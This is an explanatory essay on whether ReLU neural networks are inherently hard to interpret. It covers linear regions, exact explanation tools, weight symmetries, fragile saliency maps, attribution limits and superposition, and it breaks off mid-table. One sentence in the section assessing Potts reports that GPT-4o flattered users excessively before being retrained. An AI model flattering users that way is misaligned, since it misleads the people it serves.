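# Are ReLU networks inherently hard to interpret, and must interpretability tools be simpler than the models they explain?

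## What does it mean to say that a ReLU network is hard to interpret?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose the general structure of the calculation, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until the outputs are right. Because nobody picks those numbers by hand, even the people who built a network usually cannot explain how it spots a tumour or finishes a sentence. Interpretability research tries to work out how trained networks do these things.

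Many neural networks use a simple function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Some researchers think these networks are inherently hard to interpret and that the field should replace them. A related dispute is whether a tool for explaining a network must be simpler than the network. Many current tools are at least as large as the network they explain, and it is not obvious that something so complicated can explain anything.

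### Neurons, layers and ReLU

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, the bias, to get a total z. It then applies a non-linear function, called the activation function, to z and outputs the result. With ReLU, the result is max(0, z). For example, a neuron might have two inputs, weights of 3 and −4, and a bias of −1. Inputs of 2 and 1 give z = 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1. Inputs of 1 and 1 give z = 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, so it outputs 0, and researchers say it is off. A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs, and a deep network stacks layers so that each one receives the outputs of the layer below. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and the numbers it computes for a given input are its activations.

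Without an activation function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The single kink in ReLU is enough to change this. For example, a network can find the larger of two numbers by computing a + ReLU(b − a), where the ReLU adds the difference if b is larger and zero otherwise. With a few more such steps, it can sort a list. *ReLU Networks*, a blog essay that uses sorting as its example, starts from the puzzle that linear and ReLU layers look very limited, yet the universal approximation theorem guarantees that two layers with enough neurons can approximate practically any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, which is no reason to expect that a person could interpret them.

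ReLU became standard because it made deep networks easier to train, and interpretability played no part in the choice. Earlier networks mostly used S-shaped activation functions such as the logistic curve, which flatten out for large inputs. Calculating how a small change in an early weight would affect the final error involves multiplying together the slopes of all the activation functions in between. The slope of the logistic curve never exceeds one quarter, so ten layers of it can shrink the training signal about a millionfold. The slope of ReLU is exactly 1 whenever the neuron is on. ReLU also takes little compute, since it needs only a comparison with zero. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, used ReLU, and for some years afterwards ReLU was the default choice.

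Most large language models no longer use ReLU. The original 2017 transformer, from which they descend, used it, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z. For inputs far from zero, GELU nearly matches ReLU, turning 3 into about 2.996 and −3 into about −0.004. Near zero, it bends smoothly and dips slightly below the axis, turning −1 into about −0.16. Meta's Llama models and many other open-weight models use SwiGLU, which computes two weighted sums from the same inputs, passes one through a smooth curve much like GELU, and multiplies the results. A commenter on *On polytopes*, a post about the geometry of ReLU networks on the forum LessWrong, describes ReLU as an incidental feature of early algorithms and says the most efficient activation functions "tend to not be ReLUs". The commenter also suggests that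 the choice matters less than one might think, because whatever a shallow network can easily do with one reasonable activation function, it can usually do with another.

An argument that depends on ReLU's exact kink at zero therefore applies to today's language models only approximately, if at all. If an argument depends instead on a network's size, or on what the network must learn from its training data, it applies fully to these models, but the difficulty then comes from something other than ReLU.

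### Transparency and explanation after the fact

"Interpretable" is no clearer than "hard". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term. He proposed a distinction that the field still uses between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else users can learn from a trained model.

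Transparency comes at several levels. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word or word fragment it reads, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 5,500 years to process one word or fragment. A model is decomposable, in Lipton's terms, if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, but nobody had such a guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote, and in general nobody has one now.

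None of these levels separates neural networks from all other models. A linear model's weights are harder to interpret than they look. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. A long enough list of rules, or a deep enough tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton therefore concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable either, and adds that people have none of these forms of transparency.

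Post-hoc explanation is roughly like a person giving reasons for a decision. It can take the form of a description of the prediction in words, a picture of what a network has learned, or a comparison with similar past cases, such as earlier malignant tumours that resemble the one being diagnosed. Such explanations can be useful even when they reveal nothing about the model's mechanism. They can also be wrong about it, so researchers ask about an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes.

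Intrinsic interpretability is readability that comes from how someone designed or trained a model. A post-hoc method explains a model after training. Lipton warned that the boundary between the two is not absolute, and much current work straddles it. For example, methods that reverse-engineer a finished network are post-hoc, but they aim to uncover its mechanism. The quality of these methods depends much more on their faithfulness than on which category they fit.

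### Three kinds of difficulty

"Hard to interpret" may mean hard to analyse mathematically, hard to compute explanations for, or hard for people to understand. People arguing about ReLU networks often start with one of these meanings and end with another.

Mathematical difficulty is the difficulty of proving general facts about the function a network computes, or about where training will take it. The function a ReLU network computes is fairly easy to study because, however many layers the network has, the function is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of flat pieces joined along creases. Mathematicians know a lot about such functions, and have much less to work with when studying three nested copies of the S-shaped function tanh. Training is harder to analyze. If an engineer trains the same network twice from different random starting weights, the two runs generally end with different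 weights, and no theorem shows that one of them is the right answer.

The difficulty of computing an explanation is measured by how many steps the best possible program would need to answer an exact question about the network. *On polytopes* gives a very simple example, a single layer that applies ReLU separately to each of d numbers. Each number may be positive or negative, so the layer has 2^d possible combinations of on and off neurons. With d = 100 that is about 10^30 combinations, too many for any computer to list. Yet one short sentence describes the layer completely, so a task can be infeasible for a computer without indicating whether people can understand the network.

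A model can also be mathematically simple but hard to understand as a whole. In a balanced decision tree with a million nodes, the path from the top to any answer passes through only about twenty nodes, so a program can immediately print the reasons for any single decision. But no one could hold the whole tree in mind, and someone who wanted to know how it behaves in general would be little better off than with a neural network. How well a person can understand a model depends mostly on its size and on what they want to know about it.

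### The case for replacing neural networks, and some replies

Some critics of neural networks treat being hard to study mathematically and being hard for people to understand as nearly the same problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why not just train for interpretability* calls neural networks "inherently difficult to study mathematically and to interpret" and wants the field to replace them. The commenter argues that a model must behave in a way that interests mathematicians before people can read it, and that extra training terms meant to make a network more readable only complicate it and so make the mathematics worse. The commenter also thinks neural networks owe their position largely to momentum, and would start again with shallow algorithms that have good mathematical properties. These might serve as the first layers of a hybrid with an ordinary deep network on top, but the commenter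 doesn't see how to make such an algorithm very deep. The mathematician Joseph Van Name, who develops his own replacement models, makes a similar argument.

The argument is somewhat persuasive about training. If two runs on the same data produce different weights, then some of what an interpreter finds in either network comes from the starting point, and the interpreter has to separate it from what the data required. A model that always trained to the same result would spare people that work. The argument is much weaker when it infers that a model is readable from the fact that its mathematics is well understood. Linear regression has about as complete a theory as anything in statistics, but its weights can still mislead people about vaccines. The argument is also a poor one against ReLU in particular, because mathematicians can prove theorems about ReLU more easily than about the smooth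 functions that came before and after it.

Another reply is that the alternatives are no more readable. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts from a textbook diagram of cause and effect. The season influences both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks clear because of its labels, but the calculation doesn't use them. If "season" and "sprinkler" are replaced with random strings, the model gives exactly the same answers, though nobody can tell what it is about. The same equations could just as well describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. For Wentworth, interpretability is entirely a matter of connecting a model's internal quantities with things in the world, and labelling a node doesn't establish that connection. To check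 that a node marked "tree" really tracks trees, a researcher has to do the same work as for an unlabelled neuron, but with the neuron it is at least obvious that we don't know what it tracks.

This is right about nodes that a system has learned for itself. It is less convincing about small models that people build by hand, where the label "rain" often records that the numbers came from a rain gauge. The best objection in the discussion of the post concerns size. If a neural network needs 5,000 unlabelled parameters for some task and a probabilistic model needs five, the probabilistic model is plainly easier to interpret, and the title of Wentworth's post is false. If the numbers are a quadrillion and a trillion, the smaller model may still have some technical advantage, but nobody can read either. The reviewer who made this objection agreed with the post's main point and proposed a milder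 title, roughly that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too. Another reader doubted that the gap in size would remain on hard problems. That reader thought a probabilistic model needs far fewer parameters only when people already understand the process well enough to simplify it, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn.

These exchanges attribute much of the difficulty to a model's size rather than its type. A probabilistic model with a billion nodes, each with an accurate label and a paragraph of explanation, would be easier to interpret than a billion unlabeled numbers, but it would still be far too much for anyone to take in.

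A more general pessimistic view is that any sufficiently capable model will be impossible to interpret, whatever its parts. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes two versions of this view. In one, quality and interpretability conflict, so the best models will always be opaque. In the other, faithful explanations exist, but they grow with the systems they explain until they are useless. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Potts allows that current methods may fail, and treats the pessimism as a reason to look for better ones.

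The comparison with biology is fair as far as access goes. A researcher can record every activation in a network, change any of them and run the same input again, which no biologist can do with a brain. "Designed and built" is too strong, since people design the architecture and the training procedure, but training produces the weights. The reply works well against the claim that understanding is impossible, but less well against the worry that a faithful account would be too long to read, because perfect access does not guarantee a short explanation. Potts is also candid about interpretability's practical record. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of its internals played no part.

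### The two questions

Asking whether ReLU networks are inherently hard to interpret means asking whether ReLU causes the difficulty. If it does, replacing ReLU with another activation function, while keeping the network's size, task and training data fixed, should make the network easier to analyse, to compute explanations for, or to understand. If the difficulty remains, it has another cause, and replacing ReLU to make the network more interpretable would be wasted effort.

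The question about tools is whether they must be simpler than the networks they explain. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable*, a LessWrong post, objects that tools that translate a network's activations into ordinary language are as opaque as the models they describe, and powerful enough to add information that the activations never contained. "Simpler" could refer to the tool, with all its parameters, or to the explanation it produces, which might be a single sentence. An explanation fails if a person can't read it. People also need to be able to read the tool, unless they have another way to check that its explanations are faithful.

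## What does a ReLU network compute, and does the exact formula explain it?

For any particular input, a ReLU network calculates its output as a linear model does, by multiplying each input value by a number and adding up the products and a constant. Anyone who has the weights can work out these numbers exactly. The same formula holds exactly throughout a region of inputs, which is not possible in a smooth network because its slopes change continuously. Some very small ReLU networks are unusually easy to explain, but larger ones tend to have so many formulas, each covering so few inputs, that even an exact list of them explains little.

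### One formula for each activation pattern

A ReLU neuron in effect multiplies its weighted sum by 1 when it is on and by 0 when it is off. Suppose a network has two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output. Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the tables of weights leading into the two hidden layers and the output, and let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the biases. For a given input x, let D₁ be the table that multiplies each neuron in the first hidden layer by 1 if it is on and by 0 if it is off, and let D₂ do the same for the next layer. The first hidden layer outputs D₁(W₁x + b₁). Feeding this through the rest of the network and multiplying out the brackets gives

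f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

As long as the same neurons stay on, D₁ and D₂ don't change, so the product in front of x is a fixed set of numbers and everything after it adds up to a constant. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) derives the same formula for any number of layers. The numbers that multiply the inputs are the network's slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as one input rises and the others stay fixed, and it holds until some neuron switches on or off.

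The activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Each neuron sets one condition for the region, either that its weighted sum is above zero or that it is not. Inside the region these conditions are all linear inequalities, so the region is a convex shape with flat sides, called a polytope.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. Call the neurons A and B, and let

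A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), f = A − 2B

If both inputs are 0, f is 0. If exactly one of them is 1, then A is 1 and B is 0, so f is 1. If both are 1, then A is 2 and B is 1, so f is 0. The network therefore computes exclusive-or, which no single linear formula can compute. Two neurons could have four on-off patterns, but B can be on only when A is on, so only three occur.

| Linear region | Neurons on | Formula for f | Slopes for x₁ and x₂ |
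|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ below 0 | none | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ between 0 and 1 | A | x₁ + x₂ | 1 and 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ above 1 | A and B | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | −1 and −1 |

This table describes the network completely, and most people would accept it as an explanation. But the individual formulas can mislead. The inputs (0.49, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.5) are almost the same, and the network outputs 0.99 for both. Both slopes are 1 at the first point, so raising either input raises the output, but both are −1 at the second, so raising either input lowers it. Someone who saw only one of these formulas would know exactly what the network does around that point and have the wrong idea of what it does at the other, nearby point. To make sense of the two formulas together, a reader has to know that the points lie on opposite sides of a ridge.

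The exact formula also doesn't apply to a transformer as a whole. Attention layers multiply activations by one another, so a transformer isn't piecewise linear even if every activation function in it is ReLU. The formula does apply to the other layers taken separately.

### How many regions are there?

With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. Counting the regions therefore means counting the pieces into which the lines cut the plane, as *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) points out. Suppose that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. The first line makes two pieces. A new line that crosses k existing lines passes through k + 1 pieces and cuts each of them in two, so it adds k + 1 pieces. For n lines, the total is

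1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

With two inputs, ten neurons in general position give 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, far fewer than the 2^10 = 1,024 conceivable patterns. With ten or more inputs, they produce all 1,024.

Adding layers can increase the number of regions much faster than adding neurons to a single layer. Take the function g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Applying g to its own output gives two peaks and four straight pieces, and each further application doubles the number of pieces. Twenty layers of two neurons each produce 2^20 pieces, about a million, whereas a single layer of forty neurons with one input can produce at most 41. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a more general version in which L layers of n neurons give n^L regions.

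In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) compare what a layer does to folding paper. A layer can fold its input space so that several different areas lie on top of each other, and whatever the next layer computes on the folded space is then repeated in each of those areas. They prove that for well-chosen weights the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, which gives a lower bound on the maximum. Their upper bound for a network with N hidden neurons is 2^N, the number of conceivable on/off patterns.

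The networks people train have far fewer regions than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, considered networks with random weights, N neurons and n inputs. When N is much larger than n, the average number of regions is at most about N^n/n!, up to a constant that depends on the sizes of the slopes and biases. The number of layers doesn't appear in the bound. They then trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and counted the regions on flat two-dimensional slices of image space, each passing through two random training images and the origin. The count started at about N²/2, fell slightly, rose again, and never grew exponentially over twenty passes through the data. For a network with three layers of twenty neurons, N²/2 is 1,800, while the number of possible on/off patterns is 2^60, or about 10^18. The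 count stayed close to its starting value even when the training data were corrupted or random and extra regions would have helped the network memorise them.

This is probably because a network gets very many regions only if typical neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves in one direction. That requires either very steep slopes or precise coordination between layers, and Hanin and Rolnick think both are hard to learn through training.

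Their result is less reassuring than the word "few" in their title suggests. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so for a network with fewer than 784 neurons, their bound on the average number of regions is again 2^N. The full input space can contain an astronomical number of regions even when a small slice of it contains 1,800. They show that depth adds few regions in practice, so a trained deep network has roughly as many as a shallow one with the same number of neurons.

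A large count doesn't prove that a network is hard to understand, just as it didn't for the single layer with 2^d patterns. In the twenty-layer example above, "fold the interval in half twenty times" describes all million pieces. Montúfar and colleagues' construction gets its large counts by repeating the same computation in many places, and that regularity makes a short description possible. The count is more useful as a warning against explaining a network by writing out its formulas one by one.

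### What the exact methods deliver

In practice, nobody needs a formula for a region that contains no data. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) use this fact in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Their method, OpenBox, runs each training example through the network, notes the activation pattern, and works out the formula if the pattern is new. This keeps the task manageable because the computation grows only in proportion to the number of examples. They tested OpenBox on networks with ten hidden neurons that distinguished two kinds of clothing in small greyscale photographs. Of the 1,024 possible patterns, the data produced 78 in the network for ankle boots and bags and 23 in the network for coats and pullovers.

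The formulas reproduced the networks' outputs exactly. LIME is a popular post-hoc method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of one input. Its predictions didn't match the networks' outputs exactly, and they were far off on coats and pullovers. OpenBox was also more consistent than LIME. For about half of the images, it gave the same explanation as for the most similar other image, because both lay in the same region.

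Exactness didn't always make the formulas readable. When Chu and colleagues displayed the slopes as pictures, those for boots and bags highlighted sensible places such as the ankle and heel, but they called the slopes for coats and pullovers "cluttered". They then trained another network under constraints that kept its weights non-negative and mostly zero. Its slopes clearly showed collars and shoulders, and its test accuracy was 86.7%, against 86.8% without the constraints. They could also diagnose its errors. For example, it mistook one coat for a pullover because a scattered mosaic pattern on the cloth matched more of the pullover's features.

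A single region of this constrained network contained 98% of the training images, so the network was very nearly a linear model. That explains much of the method's success. The exact formula guaranteed that the explanation was faithful to the network, but the explanation was readable because training was constrained and the task was simple.

Sudjianto and colleagues built a similar toolkit called Aletheia and tried it on a larger network with four hidden layers of forty neurons. They trained the network to predict credit risk from about 7,900 records with 35 features each. It used 7,423 different formulas for these records, almost one per record. In 98.2% of the regions, there was only one record or all the records had the same outcome. The slopes in such a region still describe the network exactly, but the data barely constrain them, and Sudjianto and colleagues consider them unreliable.

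Their remedy is to merge neighbouring regions that have similar formulas and fit a new linear model to the data in each merged region. On the credit data, this left a single region, so an ordinary logistic regression could replace the whole network. Over a hundred repetitions, the merged models had an average AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the original networks. On a set of home loans, merging 62 regions of a ten-neuron network into three raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. Merging did worse when the true pattern was curved. On an artificial problem with two concentric circles, the AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.872.

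The merged models are simpler models trained on the same data, and they no longer describe the network exactly. Where they do as well as the network, the bank didn't need the network. This is useful to know, but it doesn't help with tasks on which simple models fail.

One can also write the list of regions as a decision tree, as Aytekin (2022) does in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*. For the exclusive-or network, the first test is whether x₁ + x₂ is above 0. If it isn't, the output is 0. If it is, the second test is whether x₁ + x₂ is above 1. The output is 2 − x₁ − x₂ if so and x₁ + x₂ if not. In general, a network with N neurons becomes a tree N tests deep, one per neuron, and the conditions in later tests depend on the earlier results. The tree has up to 2^N endpoints before one removes the impossible branches.

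A path through a decision tree is readable only if the questions along it are short. In a tree made from an image network, every question is whether a weighted sum of all the pixels exceeds a threshold. With 10,000 neurons and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a single path contains about 1.5 billion weights. Rewriting the network as a tree is correct, but the tree is no easier to read than the network.

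### Can the regions themselves be meaningful?

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) look for meaning in how the regions, or polytopes, are arranged. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the paper proposes groups of neighbouring polytopes as a better unit of description. Two polytopes that share a boundary differ in the state of only one neuron, so the network usually treats inputs on either side in much the same way. A network can therefore treat two inputs alike by placing them in nearby polytopes.

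They tested three predictions on the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2. One was that each small area of a network's activation space would have a single meaning. When they grouped GPT-2's activations using only the on-off patterns, they got coherent groups, such as "http" with "https", or different terms for the patients in a medical trial. They also predicted more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. After allowing for distance, this was true in the trained classifier but not in an untrained one. The effect was small throughout, but stronger in later layers.

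Their remaining prediction was that when a layer's activations are scaled without changing direction, the network's answer would change where boundaries were dense. Instead, they found a dense shell of boundaries between the original activations and zero, and many changes of answer much farther out, where boundaries were sparse. They consider this prediction only partly supported.

These results show that the boundaries carry some information about meaning, but not that polytopes are a better unit than directions in activation space that correspond to features, which are simpler. In the same experiments, directions extracted with a standard statistical technique mostly had a single meaning across all the polytopes. Black and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their approach, which is that polytopes describe the network completely but do not, so far, break it down into parts that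 a person can understand separately. They aren't sure whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks. Also, GPT-2 uses GELU, so its regions have blurred edges and the on-off pattern doesn't determine an exact formula.

Exact lists of formulas in general have the same weakness. A formula in terms of pixels gives the combined effect of every layer, so it doesn't show intermediate steps such as detecting an edge or a wheel. A list of ten thousand formulas also doesn't show what they have in common, and understanding the network mostly means finding that. Even with all the weights, some exact questions about a ReLU network are infeasible to answer in the worst case.

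### Different weights, same function

The local formula leaves out the intermediate steps, so a researcher might try to read the hidden neurons directly. One obstacle is that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function, and a layer of 100 neurons has about 10^158 orderings. This holds for every activation function and is mostly harmless, because each neuron keeps its role and only its position in the layer changes.

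A ReLU neuron can also be rescaled without changing the network's output. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the effect. In the exclusive-or network, neuron B could be ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10) with an outgoing weight of −0.2 instead of −2, and f would be the same for every input. The size of an individual weight or activation is therefore a poor guide to its importance unless one also looks at the weights that come after it.

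This symmetry comes from ReLU's shape. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which studies when two networks that solve the same task must have matching neurons, notes that softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, doesn't allow this rescaling. But switching activation functions doesn't always remove the symmetry. SwiGLU multiplies two weighted sums but applies a nonlinear function to only one of them, so doubling the other and halving the outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged. A researcher can also remove the ambiguity by adopting a convention, such as scaling every neuron's incoming weights to the same total size.

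A more serious ambiguity arises when networks compute the same function using neurons that do different things. Consider two ways to write x₁ + x₂:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Each neuron in the two-neuron version responds to the sum of the inputs, while each neuron in the four-neuron version responds to only one input. Testing inputs and outputs could not distinguish the versions, and their slopes are the same everywhere, but a researcher who examined the neurons would describe two different mechanisms, each correct for its own network. The four-neuron version also has four activation patterns that share the same formula, so some boundaries between regions have no effect on the output.

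The version that training produces can depend on the starting weights. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) examines networks learning a linear function by stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting the weights a little after each example. With only two hidden neurons, every exact solution has neurons that line up with the target function, as in the two-neuron version above. Wider networks have other exact solutions too, and training stays at any exact solution it reaches because they all fit every example perfectly. From small starting weights, however, training ends up close to the lined-up solutions, which include those with the smallest weights. The training procedure can therefore remove much of the ambiguity in this very simple case, but the finding may not carry over to deep networks.

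### Does the kink spoil explanations based on slopes?

Slopes are most often used to make a saliency map, which marks each pixel by how strongly the output depends on it. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) points out that for a ReLU network, the values in this map are exactly the slopes in the local formula. The map is therefore perfectly faithful within the region where that formula holds, and the question is whether ReLU's kink makes it useless outside that region.

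There is good evidence that slopes can be very unstable. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for image changes too small for people to notice that kept the network's label the same but altered the explanation as much as possible. Some of these changes moved the highlighted area away from the object the network had recognised. The attack worked on plain saliency maps and on more elaborate methods. The points (0.49, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.5) showed the same problem on a smaller scale. In a space of many thousands of pixels, a small step can cross many boundaries.

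Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, went further and made the map for one image look like the map for a completely different one. They traced the problem to curvature, which measures how quickly the slopes change as the input moves. At a ReLU kink the slope jumps, so the curvature there is infinite. They proposed replacing ReLU with softplus when computing the explanation, while leaving the network itself alone. Softplus is

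(1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz))

where β controls how sharply it bends. They proved that in a softplus network the explanation can change by at most β times the distance moved times a constant that depends on the weights. In their experiments, lowering β made the explanations much harder to manipulate.

Explanations become unstable when the slopes change rapidly. ReLU guarantees some sudden changes, but smooth activation functions can produce changes that are nearly as sudden. In the exclusive-or network, using softplus with β = 10 shrinks the slopes at the two neighbouring points from 1 and −1 to about 0.05 and −0.05, which describes the top of a ridge reasonably well. With β = 1,000, the slopes are again almost exactly 1 and −1, although the function is still smooth. A network with GELU can likewise imitate a kink arbitrarily closely by using large weights into a neuron and small weights out of it.

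Smoothing also changes the network's outputs. At β = 10, they are about 0.86 at both points instead of 0.99, so the slopes are those of a somewhat different function from the original network. A lower β makes explanations more stable but less faithful to the original.

Other failures are unrelated to the kink. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, averages the slope for each input along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies each average by the change in that input. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the two ends, a property called completeness. For the exclusive-or network, take (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input. Both slopes are 1 for the first half of the line and −1 for the second half, so both inputs get a score of zero, even though changing either one from 1 to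 0 would change the output from 0 to 1.

Changing the activation function would not fix this. Exclusive-or outputs 0 at both the baseline and the point being explained, so complete scores must add up to zero. The two inputs play identical roles, so any complete method that treats them equally must give each a score of zero. SHAP, another popular method, averages the effect of adding each input over every possible order, and it also gives each input zero.

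*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. For any sufficiently flexible class of models, the paper shows that such scores can be no better than random guessing for answering questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output.

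An example with one input that moves from a baseline of 0 to 1 shows why. The functions x², 2x − x² and 3x − 2x² all go from 0 to 1, so a complete method gives the input a score of 1 in every case. But at x = 1, their slopes are 2, 0 and −1. All three functions are smooth, and smooth networks can approximate them and their slopes as closely as one likes. The theorems are therefore no reason to prefer GELU or softplus to ReLU. They also don't cover plain slopes, which aren't complete. A slope correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, but that change may have to be very small.

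### Two recent repairs

Two newer methods try to get clearer pictures from trained ReLU networks by departing from the exact slopes. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping Into the Black Box*, runs the network normally but changes how it computes slopes. The exact calculation multiplies by 1 for a neuron that is on and by 0 for one that is off. His "excitation pullbacks" instead multiply by the logistic function of z/0.3, where z is the neuron's weighted sum. This multiplier rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z increases, so a neuron that is barely on or barely off counts for about half. With a single hidden layer, this gives exactly the same slopes as softplus with β of about 3.3, but the network's outputs don't change. At the two points on either side of the exclusive-or ridge, the slopes are about −0.02 and −0.05, so the contradiction disappears.

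Satkiewicz applied the method to three standard image classifiers, ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121. The ordinary slopes looked like noise, while the modified ones showed recognisable features of the objects, and one setting worked for all three networks. He takes this as a sign that a ReLU network contains a simpler linear model that noise in the slopes normally hides. His evidence is entirely visual, with no numerical test of faithfulness, and a picture that looks sensible to people may still be a poor account of what the network uses. He also says the results were harder to reproduce with newer ResNet50 weights, and that extending the method to attention isn't straightforward.

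Lim and colleagues instead leave some neurons out. They select a path, a connected set of neurons that contribute strongly to the answer, and compute slopes through those neurons only. Their main example is a small network that, near the input (1, 4), computes

f = (−x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 1

Each bracket is the output of one hidden neuron. Raising x₂ increases both brackets equally, so the effects cancel and the exact slope for x₂ is zero. Lim and colleagues regard the exact formula as mixing evidence for and against the network's answer, because the subtracted bracket counts against it. They keep only the (−x₁ + x₂) part, and x₂ then appears to count toward the answer.

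The shorter explanation is clearer, but it wrongly implies that a slight rise in x₂ would change the output. It shows one of the reasons for the answer and leaves out a reason against it that is equally sensitive to x₂. A user may still want a partial explanation like this. In a photograph of a fox, separate paths highlighted the eyes and an ear. When a network labelled a picture of a mantis as a prison, the path for "prison" highlighted a background that looked like bars.

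Lim and colleagues also tested their method on a VGG-16 image classifier with ten classes. One test inserts the pixels a method ranks as most important first and measures how quickly the network's performance rises. Their method scored 0.936, the best of seven, against 0.822 for plain slopes. Another test deletes the most important pixels first, and lower scores are better. Their method came third with 0.179, against 0.255 for plain slopes. Integrated gradients scored 0.926 and 0.176, achieving most of the improvement over plain slopes without leaving out any neurons or smoothing any kinks.

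## Why do single neurons mix several concepts, and is ReLU the cause?

A researcher can try to read a network one neuron at a time instead of listing its formulas. This sometimes works, as with the neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 that respond to curves and very little else. But another neuron in the same network responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons with several meanings polysemantic and those with only one monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are especially common in language models. A researcher who sees that one is active can't tell from that alone which of its meanings applies.

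The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, and a layer's dimensions are the separate numbers it outputs.

### Storing more features than there is room for

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this. They used artificial data, so they knew what the true features were. Each input x is a list of n features, and each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, by computing h = Wx. It then tries to recover the list using the same weights in reverse:

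x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and the table WᵀW shows how much each direction overlaps with every other. Features stored at right angles don't interfere, but at most m directions can all be at right angles to one another. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Elhage and colleagues also trained the same model without the ReLU for comparison.

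With 20 features and five hidden numbers, the linear model always stored the five most important features and ignored the rest. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones that overlapped, starting with the less important ones. It first put them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, then in more crowded arrangements.

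### Two features in one number

The smallest example has two features and one hidden number, h = x₁ − x₂. The network reconstructs x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h).

| x₁ and x₂ | h | Read back without ReLU | Read back with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 and 1 | −1 | −1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

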